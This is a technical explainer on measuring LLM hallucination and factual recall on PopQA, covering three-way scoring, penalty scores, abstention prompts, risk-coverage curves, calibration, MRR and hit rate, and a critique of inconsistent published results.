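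Some recent models also avoid much of the expected rise in false statements. When GPT-5.4 could choose which facts to list, its precision was almost as high for obscure subjects as for well-known ones. This is consistent with the statistical argument, under which errors are unavoidable only for a calibrated base model. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a system that would never hallucinate, however obscure the subject, because it answers a fixed set of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else.

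None of these studies traces the same PopQA questions from the training text to the wrong answer. The experiments on displacement use artificial facts, those on familiarity leave out half-known subjects, and the comparison of base and tuned models doesn't include how often each fact appeared in training. Combining their findings into one explanation is therefore an inference. A direct test would need an open model with searchable training text, so that researchers could count each fact's appearances, measure the familiarity signal for its subject, and compare the model's answers before and after instruction tuning.

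## Computing a hallucination rate

PopQA's only measure is accuracy. Subtracting it from 100% doesn't give a hallucination rate, because the remainder includes questions the model declined as well as questions it answered falsely, and one group can grow while the other shrinks. When Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" if it didn't know, its accuracy on PopQA halved, but the share of questions it answered falsely also fell, from about 52% to 6%.

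To measure hallucination, a tester has to sort the replies into three groups: correct, wrong and declined. C, W and D are the numbers of replies in each group, and N = C + W + D is the number of questions.

### Three denominators

Three different fractions can go by the name "hallucination rate":

- W/N is the share of all questions that drew a false answer.
- W/(C + W) is the share of the model's answers that were false.
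- W/(W + D) is the share of questions without a correct answer on which the model stated something false instead of declining.

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) calls W/N the hallucination rate and W/(C + W) the selective risk. The hallucination rate equals the selective risk times coverage, (C + W)/N, which is the share of questions the model answered.

The choice of denominator can change which model looks better. Here are two invented models, each tested on 1,000 questions:

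| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 350 |
| Wrong | 250 | 150 |
| Declined | 50 | 500 |
| W/N | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| W/(C + W) | 26.3% | 30.0% |
| W/(W + D) | 83.3% | 23.1% |

Model B makes fewer false statements, but a larger share of its answers are false. By the third rate, Model A looks more than three times as bad as Model B.

W/N is useful for estimating how many false statements a model will make on a batch of questions, but a model can lower it by declining questions at random. If A randomly declined half of the questions it now answers, its W/N would fall to about 12.5%, below B's, though it would be no better at identifying the questions it would get wrong. Its selective risk would stay at about 26.3%.

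Selective risk is the error rate among the questions a model answers, so it does not reflect how rarely the model answers. With the instruction to say "I don't know", Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a low selective risk of 12.1% on PopQA, but it answered only about 30 questions, so the 95% margin of error was 11.3 percentage points.

W/(W + D) covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and it can rise when the model improves. If A learned the 50 facts it had declined to state, it would make the same number of false statements, but its rate would rise from 83.3% to 100%. A published hallucination rate therefore means little without its denominator. A tester who publishes C, W and D lets readers compute whichever rate they need.

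### Putting a price on wrong answers

Another approach combines the three counts into one score, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −p for a wrong answer. Over 1,000 questions, model A scores 700 − 250p and model B scores 350 − 150p. The models tie at p = 3.5, with A ahead at lower values of p and B ahead at higher ones.

At p = 3.5, though, both models score −175, and a model that declined every question would score 0. A's score falls below zero at p = 2.8 and B's at about 2.3. B is therefore never the best of the three, because A outscores it whenever p is below 3.5, and declining every question outscores it whenever p is above about 2.3.

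The penalty also determines when a guess is worthwhile. If a model has a probability q of being right, answering earns q − p(1 − q) on average, which is above zero only when

q > p/(1 + p).

With p = 3.5, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 78%. Accuracy is the case p = 0, where any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. Kalai and colleagues state more generally that if a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, declining is never the best reply, whatever the model's confidence in each possible answer. They checked ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric might still rank such a reply below a fairly good one that contained false statements.

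To stop rewarding guesses, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that existing tests state a confidence threshold t in the prompt and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper gives 2 points at 75%, which doesn't fit its formula.) The paper concedes that the ideal penalty would depend on the harm a mistake does in a particular use, which a general test can't account for. Stating a threshold at least applies the same rule to every model, even if the number is arbitrary.

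A model that declines to answer may be withholding a correct answer. GPT-5 mini's false answers dropped to 6%, but its forced guesses show that it had withheld the answer to 53% of the PopQA questions it could answer correctly. A penalty score reflects this loss because the model forgoes a point for each correct answer it withholds, whereas W/N does not.

PopQA's own scoring corresponds to a penalty of p = 0. A tester who has saved the three counts can apply any other penalty afterwards, but a model that was not told the penalty could not have adjusted its answers to it.

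### How researchers came to count three kinds of reply

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Head-to-Tail*, used the three-way split on questions much like PopQA's. They made 18,171 questions from templates and databases of films, books, academic work and general knowledge, then asked models for brief answers, or "unsure" if they weren't confident. They reported accuracy, hallucination rate (W/N) and missing rate (D/N), which add up to 100%. These are some of their results, with the selective risk calculated from them:

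| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 30.9% | 19.7% | 49.4% | 38.9% |
| ChatGPT | 20.3% | 14.1% | 65.6% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 11.8% | 34.0% | 54.2% | 74.2% |
| LLaMA, 33 billion weights | 18.2% | 80.0% | 1.8% | 81.5% |

The older LLaMA model had higher accuracy than Llama 2 but made more than twice as many false statements. ChatGPT had the lowest hallucination rate, but GPT-4's answers were slightly more reliable.

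The denominator affects whether GPT-4 appears to hallucinate more about obscure subjects. As a share of all questions, its false answers fell from 23.3% for the most popular subjects to 15.9% for the least popular. As a share of the questions it answered, they rose from about 37% to 46%. The first rate fell because GPT-4 declined to answer far more often when the subject was obscure. For Llama 2, both rates rose as subjects became less popular.

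The prompt also affected the hallucination rate. In a hand check of 150 questions, removing the "unsure" option raised ChatGPT's rate by 13 points. The normal prompt had two solved examples, one with an answer and one with "unsure". When Sun and colleagues replaced the answered example with one of the same kind as the test question, ChatGPT answered more often. On the least popular subjects, correct answers rose by 5.9 points and false ones by 9.7. The solved examples in the usual PopQA prompt all give an answer, so they probably discourage declining. A prompt used to measure declined answers should include an example of one.

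*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 difficult questions written by people, with each answer graded "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and did not attempt the other 35.0%. GPT-4o's accuracy is 9 percentage points higher, but the two models score about the same if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses 0.38.

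Wei and colleagues also combined the counts into an F-score, the harmonic mean of C/N and C/(C + W). It simplifies to

F = 2C/(2C + 2W + D).

The F-score was 38.4% for GPT-4o and 35.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wei and colleagues point out that the metric is flawed because a guess with at least a 50% chance of being right always raises the expected score. Calculating how one extra answer changes the F-score shows that the threshold is actually lower, at half the current F-score, or about 19% for GPT-4o.

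The penalty score doesn't have this loophole, but it can be harsh. With p = 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are right. The best of the eight models, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 47.0% of its attempted answers right.

A more recent test shows that models with similar knowledge can differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models to write short overviews of random Wikidata subjects and to include three particular facts in each. A first check compared each overview with a description of the subject. A match means the model described the right subject, though the three facts could still be wrong. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both wrote matching overviews in 38.8% of cases. But Llama declined 31.2% of the requests and wrote a mismatched overview for 30.0%, while Gemma declined only 2.5%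 and wrote a mismatched one for 58.7%.

Robertson and colleagues leave declined replies out of the denominator of their published rate, which is 43.6% for Llama and 60.2% for Gemma. The gap between the models is 17 points by this measure and 29 points when declined replies are included. Llama's lower rate with declined replies included therefore comes partly from declining more often and partly from getting more of its attempts right. The figures are approximate because the automatic check agreed with people only 79% of the time.

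In the same test, GPT-5 mini declined 49.7% of the requests, and 7.7% of its overviews were mismatched. GPT-5 declined 10.1%, and 8.2% of its overviews were mismatched. The larger model was almost as reliable while answering nearly twice as often. Claude Sonnet 4 also declined about half the requests, so scoring models by accuracy hasn't led all of them to guess.

Credit for declining can also be too generous. *KGHaluBench* gives a model 1 of 3 points for declining to answer, so a model that always declined would score about 33% before the adjustment for difficulty. Llama-3.1-8B scored 28.9% and Gemma-2-9B scored 19.5%.

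### Which replies count as declined

All these rates depend on recognising when a model declines to answer. The simplest way is to tell the model to reply with a set phrase when it declines, then search for that phrase, as Sun and colleagues did with "unsure". If the model doesn't follow the instruction, the tester needs a longer list of phrases or a second model as judge. Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge, read 300 of its judgements and disagreed with two.

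Hedged answers are a common source of scoring errors. A search for "not sure" counts "I'm not sure, but I think he was a politician" as declined, while a search for the gold answer counts it as correct. Under the instructions for the SimpleQA judge, a hedged reply is correct if it contains the right answer and nothing that contradicts it, and a wrong answer is still wrong if the model hedges. A PopQA tester who relies on string matching should search for declined answers before gold answers, because short gold answers such as "pol" can match inside words like "apologize". The tester should then read the replies that contain both a hedge and an answer.

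Sun and colleagues counted blank replies as declined, which was reasonable for their models. But a reasoning model that reaches its token limit before it answers also leaves a blank, and counting that as declined would make the model seem cautious when the limit was badly chosen. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* has a separate column for replies that the marking program couldn't parse.

On PopQA, the largest known source of misfiled replies is requests for clarification. When a question gives only an ambiguous name, a model may ask which person or work the user means. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, sampled 32 replies per question from three small models and used Claude Opus 5.5 to find these requests. The third column is calculated from their counts:

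| Model | PopQA replies that asked for clarification | PopQA questions with at least one such reply | TriviaQA test replies that asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b-it | 4.0% | 13% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.6% | 53% | 1.35% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.7% | 65% | 0.96% |

String matching marked all these requests for clarification as wrong answers, as PopQA's standard rule normally would. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly, and a two-way marker counts the other 80 replies as wrong. If about 22 of those were requests for clarification, the true W/N is 58% rather than 80%, and the selective risk is 74% rather than 80%. An error of this size is larger than many published differences between models.

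Asking "Which *Black* do you mean?" is arguably the best reply to "Who was the director of Black?" The SimpleQA judge would count it as not attempted, but a separate fourth category is better for PopQA, because a model that could give the right answer may still ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. The percentages come from models with 2 to 3 billion weights and from random sampling, so larger models may behave differently. Telling the model to give only a name should reduce these requests, though it may turn some of them into guesses.

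### Encouraging models to decline on PopQA

The most detailed study of declined answers on PopQA is the one by Zong and colleagues, who ran all 14,267 questions. Their method, I-CALM, changes only the prompt and has three parts:

- The model states its confidence in each answer as a decimal between 0 and 1.
- The prompt announces +1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know".
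- A system instruction lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence.

The points are only mentioned in the prompt and aren't used to train the model. If the model says "I don't know", it must also give its best guess and a confidence in the same reply. The guess doesn't count as an answer, but researchers can use it to check whether the model declined the right questions.

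J is the sum of two shares, error capture and retention, minus 1. Error capture is the share of the model's wrong final answers and guesses that were on questions it had declined. Retention is the share of its correct final answers and guesses that were on questions it had answered outright. J is 1 for a model that declines exactly the questions it would get wrong and 0 for one that declines at random. GPT-5 mini with I-CALM had an error capture of 0.636 and a retention of 0.808, so its J was 0.444.

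The table compares I-CALM with a plain prompt, a simple permission to say "I don't know", and a confidence cut-off. For the cut-off, the researchers asked for answers with confidences, ranked the answers by confidence, and kept the highest-ranked ones until coverage equalled I-CALM's. The W/N column is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Model | Method | Coverage | Wrong among answers | W/N | J |
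|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | plain prompt | 97% | 53.3% | 52% | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" allowed | 29.0% | 22.0% | 6% | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini | confidence cut-off | 56.4% | 32.3% | 18% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 mini | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 20% | 0.44 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | plain prompt | 99.9% | 44.4% | 44% | 0.00 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | "I don't know" allowed | 70.4% | 32.5% | 23% | 0.31 |
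| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | confidence cut-off | 70.6% | 33.0% | 23% | 0.33 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 23% | 0.38 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | plain prompt | 96.3% | 68.3% | 66% | 0.05 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | "I don't know" allowed | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0% | 0.01 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | confidence cut-off | 44.7% | 57.1% | 26% | 0.28 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 23% | 0.49 |

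I-CALM clearly reduced false answers compared with the plain prompt, and it avoided the near-total abstention that permission to abstain caused in Llama when used alone. Its advantage over the confidence cut-off is much less consistent: it did worse on GPT-5 mini, hardly differed in error rate on Gemini and did clearly better on Llama. The reported average improvement in J over the cut-off, 28.7%, is the mean of a fall of 8% and rises of 16% and 78%, so most of it comes from Llama, a small and fairly old model.

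Removing the announced points from the prompt raised GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 76% and its share of wrong answers from 36% to 43%. Removing the five principles had a similar but smaller effect. Removing the request for a confidence figure lowered coverage to 25%, and the model declined many more questions that it could have answered correctly. Asking for a number seems to have kept the model from declining when it was only slightly uncertain.

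The announced points did not work as a payoff that the model tried to maximise. With +1, −1 and a reward g for declining, answering is worthwhile only when q − (1 − q) > g, or

q > (1 + g)/2.

The required confidence is 60% for a reward of 0.2 and 90% for a reward of 0.8, so coverage should fall steeply between the two. In tests with the points but without the principles, coverage fell only from 68.8% to 64.8%. Removing the reward had a larger effect, raising coverage to 84.8%.

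The same was true at extreme values. Raising the penalty from 1 point to 100 left the share of wrong answers almost unchanged, at 42.5% compared with 41.8%. With 40 points for declining and only 1 for a correct answer, a model that maximised its points would never answer, but GPT-5 mini still answered 68% of the questions it could get right. The offer of a reward apparently worked only as a general prompt to be careful.

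This is a problem for Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state a threshold in the prompt, because the numbers had little effect on at least one model. However, Zong and colleagues ran that model, GPT-5 mini, with minimal reasoning. A model that can calculate the break-even point before answering may follow the numbers more closely.

### Comparing models at the same coverage

Models differ in how readily they answer, and a prompt can change this, so a comparison of hallucination rates partly compares caution. A risk–coverage curve removes much of that difference. To draw one, the tester:

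1. gets an answer and a confidence score for every question, including a forced guess where the model declined;
2. sorts the answers from most to least confident;
3. computes, for each k, the share of wrong answers among the k most confident ones;
4. plots that share (the risk) against k/N (the coverage).

Suppose a model answers ten questions and, from most to least confident, its answers are right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong, wrong. The risk is 0% at 20% coverage, 20% at 50% coverage and 50% at full coverage. If the model's confidence carried no information, the risk would be about 50% at every level of coverage. A lower curve is better. If two models' curves cross, the better model depends on how many questions the user needs answered.

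Model B answers 500 questions with a risk of 30%. If model A kept only its 500 most confident answers, its risk would be about 26.3% even if its confidence were unrelated to accuracy, and lower if its more confident answers were more often correct. A is therefore the better model at B's coverage, but people who use A without this cutoff will still get more false statements than people who use B.

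On PopQA, the risk can rise quickly with coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares abstention methods at equal coverage. In one set of its PopQA results, selecting answers by confidence gave a risk of 24.5% at 15.2% coverage and 53.1% at 36.7% coverage. If a table omitted coverage, a method that answered 15% of the questions could look twice as reliable as one that answered 37%, only because it answered fewer.

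Zong and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini under many combinations of points and principles, and the results lie close to a single curve, with lower risk when the model answered fewer questions. Much of the prompts' effect was therefore to change how often the model answered. Both the curve and J depend on the forced guesses, and a model that has just said "I don't know" may guess less accurately than it could, which would make its decision to decline look more justified than it was.

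The confidence score can come from several sources. The model can state it, as in I-CALM. A tester with access to token probabilities can instead use their geometric mean over the answer, though instruction tuning makes these probabilities less trustworthy. For GPT-4o mini on PopQA, the two scores had a correlation of about 0.54, so they are not interchangeable. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and used the share of replies that gave the most common answer. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but running it on all of PopQA would take more than 1.4 million calls.

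### Calibration error

The risk–coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so halving every score wouldn't change it. A user who sees a score of 0.9 also needs to know whether the model is calibrated, meaning that answers with that score are right 90% of the time.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the distance from this ideal. The tester divides the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and computes

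ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in the bin and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 60 are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.3, of which 30 are right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.15.

A model that answers 45% of the questions correctly and always states a confidence of 0.45 has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score penalizes this. It is the mean of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This model scores about 0.25, while a perfect forecaster scores 0.

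Over all the PopQA questions, including forced guesses, I-CALM had a lower ECE than the prompt that asked only for a confidence:

| Model | ECE, confidence only | ECE, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.172 | 0.104 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.389 | 0.332 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.533 | 0.446 |

Even with I-CALM, Llama's stated confidence was off by about 45 points on average. I-CALM improved GPT-5 mini's calibration but was worse than the plain cut-off at choosing which questions to answer, so calibration should be measured separately.

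GPT-4o mini's ECE stayed between 0.38 and 0.41 whether it stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, 0 to 20 or 0 to 100. When it chose to answer, it usually stated a confidence close to 0.9 or above, even for many wrong answers. Wei and colleagues also found that models overstated their confidence on SimpleQA. The frequency with which o1-preview repeated an answer was a better guide than its stated confidence, and roughly matched how often the answer was right.

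A single ECE for all of PopQA can hide which questions a model is overconfident about. Zong and colleagues ranked the questions by how often their answers were viewed (`o_pop`, instead of the usual `s_pop`) and compared the top and bottom thirds. Among the questions that GPT-5 mini chose to answer under I-CALM, the ECE was 0.076 for the most viewed third and 0.251 for the least viewed. A confidence cut-off chosen on popular facts would therefore let through many more false answers about rare ones than the tester expected.

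## Hit rate, reciprocal rank and probability over a list of answers

Accuracy and the hallucination rate depend on one answer per question, so a near miss counts the same as complete ignorance. Suppose two models call Thomas McMurtry, the test pilot, a politician. The first gave "politician" a probability of 40% and "test pilot" 35%, while the second gave "test pilot" almost none. Both are marked wrong, though a small change in the question's wording might be enough for the first model to answer correctly.

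Liu and colleagues used base models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families to produce ranked lists of answers to PopQA questions. They needed the lists for PretrainRL, their method of training a model to suppress its most probable wrong answers, and also used them to compute hit rate, mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and the probability of the right answer.

### How beam search makes the list

Greedy decoding follows a single path, while beam search follows the k most probable partial answers at each step. Here is an invented example with k = 2, for the capital of Arno, where the right answer is Florence:

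1. The most probable first tokens are "Rome" (0.50), "Flor" (0.30) and "Pisa" (0.10). The search keeps the first two and drops "Pisa" for good.
2. It extends both. The answer ends after "Rome" with probability 0.90, and "Flor" becomes "Florence" and then ends with probability 0.90.
3. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the final list: "Rome" with 0.45 and "Florence" with 0.27.

Liu and colleagues set k to 50. Their prompt asked for an answer in as few words as possible and included two solved examples, one about a capital and one about an actor's job.

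A list of fifty entries can contain far fewer than fifty different answers, because several may name the same thing. The order also depends on how the tester scores answers of different lengths, since each extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "BMW", which makes an engine called B58, ranked first. "Volvo" came second by the plain product but third, behind "BMW Group", after a correction for length.

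### The three measures on four questions

For each question, let r be the position of the first correct answer on the list. The reciprocal rank is 1/r, or 0 if the list has no correct answer. With N questions, of which H have a correct answer somewhere on the list,

hit rate = H / N

MRR = (sum of the reciprocal ranks) / N

mean probability = (sum of the right answers' probabilities) / H.

The first two are standard measures for any system that returns a ranked list, as Amayuelas, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Methods for Logical Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, explain. (When a search engine supplies text to a model, its hit rate refers to a list of passages.)

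The third divides by H because Liu and colleagues count the probability only when the list contains the right answer. Their results confirm this, since one version of Qwen3-8B has a mean probability of 42.1% and a hit rate of 22.2%. The mean could not exceed the hit rate if questions without a hit counted as zeros.

The table applies the measures to four PopQA questions. The positions and probabilities are invented, except for Yungay, which is an example from Liu and colleagues:

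| Question | Position of right answer | Its probability | Hit | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is George Rankin's occupation? | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| What is Thomas McMurtry's occupation? | 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 |
| What is Yungay the capital of? | 29 | 5.6 × 10⁻³³ | 1 | 0.034 |
| Who was the director of *The White Suit*? | not on the list | – | 0 | 0 |

The right answer ranks first for one of the four questions, so accuracy is 25%. The hit rate is 3/4 = 75%, the MRR is 1.284/4 = 32.1%, and the mean probability is 0.65/3 = 21.7%.

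If the right answer about Yungay drops off the list, the hit rate falls to 50% and the MRR to 31.3%, but the mean probability rises to 32.5%, because it covers only the hits and the weakest one is gone. The same thing happened when Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on the comparison between right and wrong answers. Its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 9.7% and its hit rate from 31.6% to 18.1%, while its mean probability rose from 12.4% to 33.9%. Multiplying the mean probability by the hit rate gives an average over all the questions, which rose much less, from 3.9% to 6.1%.

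Hit rate has a different weakness. With a cutoff of 50, it treats first place like fiftieth and position 51 like position 5,000. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (2022) considers it less suitable for comparing models because it ignores differences in rank beyond the cutoff. MRR changes most when an answer moves near the top of the list and hardly at all further down, so *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (2020) describes it as a soft version of the hit rate.

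### Whether the Yungay hit counts as knowledge

The right answer to the Yungay question is "Yungay Province". Liu and colleagues take its presence on the list as a sign that the model retains a latent memory of the fact, but the evidence for this is weak.

The probability for "Yungay Province" is extremely small. Qwen3 models choose among 151,936 tokens, according to Huang and colleagues, so picking tokens at random would produce any given string of six tokens with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³². That is about 15 times the figure for "Yungay Province", which is probably shorter than six tokens. The figure may include text that the model wrote after the answer, since base models tend to keep going. If it doesn't, the lower part of the list is close to noise.

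The position of "Yungay Province" in the list is also unimpressive. Gekhman and colleagues define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which the model scores the right one higher. If "Yungay Province" is the only right answer on the list, it ranks above 21 of the 49 wrong ones, for a score of 21/49 = 0.43. A random order would average 0.5.

A model could also make up this answer without having learned anything about Yungay, by adding a common word for an administrative area to the name in the question. A tester could check this by asking about invented towns. If "X Province" also ranks around 29th for those, the hit reflects a naming pattern.

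MRR gives the answer only 0.034 of a point, which seems about right for such doubtful evidence, while a hit rate at k = 50 gives it full credit.

### How close the base models came

These are the PopQA results for base models before any extra training:

| Model | Accuracy | MRR | Hit rate | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1% | 15.2% | 31.6% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3% | 18.6% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
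| Qwen3-14B | 19.4% | 21.9% | 41.6% | 20.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 23.7% | 26.4% | 48.7% | 23.1% |

The MRR shows that the models mostly did not come close to answering the questions they got wrong, even though the hit rates are about twice the accuracies. A right answer in second place counts as half a correct answer in the MRR and adds nothing to accuracy, yet Qwen3-4B's MRR is only 2.1 percentage points above its accuracy. If both figures come from the same list, the right answer was in second place for at most 4% of the questions. It was in first place for 13%, lower down for at least 14%, and missing for 68%.

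The average reciprocal rank of the hits below first place is

(MRR − accuracy) / (hit rate − accuracy).

This is about 0.11 for all three Qwen3 models, the same as if each of those answers were in ninth place. Larger models had more right answers on their lists and also put a larger share of them first, rising from 41% at 4 billion weights to 47% at 14 billion. The improvement is steady over this narrow range of sizes, although Liu and colleagues say that size has a limited effect on the problem.

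Instruction tuning seems to shorten the list of plausible answers. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B had a hit rate of 24.1%, which was 7.5 points below the base model's, while its accuracy was only 2.4 points lower.

All these scores depend heavily on the prompt and the marking rule. Huang and colleagues report 34.2% accuracy for the base version of Qwen3-8B on 12,509 PopQA questions, more than twice the 16.3% in the table.

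### Checking the figures against each other

Accuracy, MRR and hit rate constrain one another when they come from the same list. A question adds 1 to the accuracy count only if its reciprocal rank is 1, and its reciprocal rank is above 0 only if the list has a hit. Therefore

accuracy ≤ MRR ≤ hit rate.

Amayuelas and colleagues tested programs for answering queries over a database. One had an MRR of 43.9% and put the right answer first 33.9% of the time, so its MRR was the higher of the two, as usual. Their tables give another variant exactly the same figures for both measures, averaging 45.8%. This must be a mistake, because their programs rank every possible answer, so the two measures could be equal only if every right answer came first, which would make both 100%.

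Four of the 18 PopQA rows in the main comparison by Liu and colleagues break the inequality. Three of them belong to Iterative RPO, a rival training method:

| Model and training | Accuracy | MRR | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Iterative RPO | 32.5% | 25.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, Iterative RPO | 41.2% | 32.3% | 48.1% |
| Llama3-8B, Iterative RPO | 33.8% | 22.6% | 32.6% |
| Llama3-8B, PretrainRL | 50.2% | 38.6% | 51.4% |

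In the third row, accuracy even exceeds the hit rate, so some replies were marked correct although none of the 50 listed answers were. The accuracy in these rows must come from different output or a different marking rule, unless someone copied a number wrongly.

Greedy decoding, the most obvious source of the other output, probably doesn't explain the gap of more than 11 points in the last row of the table. The greedy answer isn't always the first one on a beam-search list, but the difference in accuracy is usually small. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on 13,635 questions from three other datasets. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 50.0% with greedy decoding and 53.0% with a beam of eight, while the gap in the table is in the opposite direction.

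Copying errors are quite possible. Another table, which compares ways of choosing wrong answers for training, lists the untrained Qwen3 models' EntityQuestions figures as their PopQA figures.

A reader can still work out roughly what the accuracy of the list was. Every hit below first place adds between 1/k and 1/2 to the sum of reciprocal ranks, so the share of questions with the right answer first must lie between

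2 × MRR − hit rate and (MRR − hit rate/k) / (1 − 1/k).

For Llama3-8B after PretrainRL, the limits are 25.9% and 38.4%. The model started at 23.7%, so it gained between 2 and 15 points on the list, whereas the reported accuracies imply a gain of 26. Its hit rate rose only slightly, from 48.7% to 51.4%.

### Gains from training on the test questions

The Qwen3 results after PretrainRL satisfy the inequality, and the gains look very large:

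| Model after PretrainRL | Accuracy | MRR | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 40.5% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6% | 51.5% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63.4% | 65.6% | 84.3% |

To get these results, Liu and colleagues removed PopQA subjects with more than one answer. For each relation, they collected the 20 answers that the model gave most often. They then paired each question's right answer with five wrong ones drawn at random from that pool, and trained the model both to prefer the right answer and to predict it as ordinary text.

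The training questions appear to be the test questions. The paper lists 12,518 PopQA questions in its evaluation set. It describes the training set as about 13,000 PopQA questions repeated three times, for 38,000 samples, which is close to three times 12,518 (37,554). It describes no held-out portion. With three repetitions and five pairs per question, each right answer probably appeared about 15 times in training.

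The gains therefore measure how well a model can memorise a given list of facts, not whether it would do better on little-known facts outside the list. Consistent with memorisation, the largest model gained the most accuracy (44 points) and the smallest the least (25). Gains were also smaller on EntityQuestions, which has far more facts to learn. Qwen3-4B rose there from 16.4% to 28.2%.

Memorising facts efficiently is still useful, and the comparison between training methods is fair as long as they all used the same questions. Qwen3-4B reached 30.0% when trained on the right answers alone. It reached only 24.8% when Liu and colleagues also trained it to suppress wrong answers, but took these from the most popular tenth of answers in the dataset instead of the model's own answers. Suppressing wrong answers therefore seems to help only if they are ones the model tends to give.

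The training lowered Qwen3-4B's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 71.8% to 66.1%, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 83.6% to 81.0%. Its score on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, rose from 14.5% to 17.2%.

To find out whether the method improves recall more generally, researchers would have to split PopQA by subject, train on one part and test on the other. Even then, some of the gain could come from learning the expected form of the answers or which answers are common for each relation. Training a second model on the same questions, with the answers shuffled within each relation, would measure that part of the gain.

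### A baseline of common answers

Guessing raises accuracy on relations with few possible answers, and allowing fifty guesses per question raises the hit rate even more. Of the 12,518 questions that Liu and colleagues used, 3,245 (26%) ask about country, colour, religion, occupation or genre. If 50 common answers covered nearly all of these, a list with no information about any subject would have a hit rate of almost 26% on the whole set, even if it missed every other question. Qwen3-4B's hit rate on the whole set is 31.6%.

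The true coverage is probably lower, especially for genre, which has many possible values. A tester can measure it with a simple baseline:

1. For each relation, count how often each answer occurs in facts outside the test, for example in other Wikidata triples.
2. Put the 50 most common answers in order of frequency.
3. Use that same list for every question about the relation, and compute its hit rate and MRR.

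Both measures can be high for a relation with few possible answers. Suppose red, blue and green were the right answers to 50%, 30% and 20% of the colour questions. Giving the list "red, blue, green" for every question would produce a hit rate of 100% and an MRR of 0.50 + 0.30/2 + 0.20/3 = 71.7%.

Only a model's margin over this baseline is evidence that it knows something about the subjects. A hit rate of 92% on country questions is weak evidence if the fixed list gets 90%. The results should be reported separately for each relation, as with accuracy, and alongside the baseline.

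The fixed list wouldn't catch answers that a model can construct from the question, such as "Yungay Province". To catch those, the tester needs the invented names described above.

### The rank of the first token

Beam search needs 50 partial answers per question. Another way to look for a right answer below the model's top choice, which takes less computation, is to run the model once and find the rank of the right answer's first token among all possible next tokens.

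Huang and colleagues did this for instruction-tuned models on questions that they had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 0.95. The columns show how often the right first token was among the most probable 1, 5, 10 or 100:

| Model and questions | Top 1 | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 100 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PopQA | 1.9% | 20.9% | 30.9% | 65.3% | 42 |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 7.2% | 46.1% | 62.2% | 91.7% | 6 |
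| Qwen-8B, PopQA | 1.6% | 28.1% | 43.2% | 81.0% | 16 |
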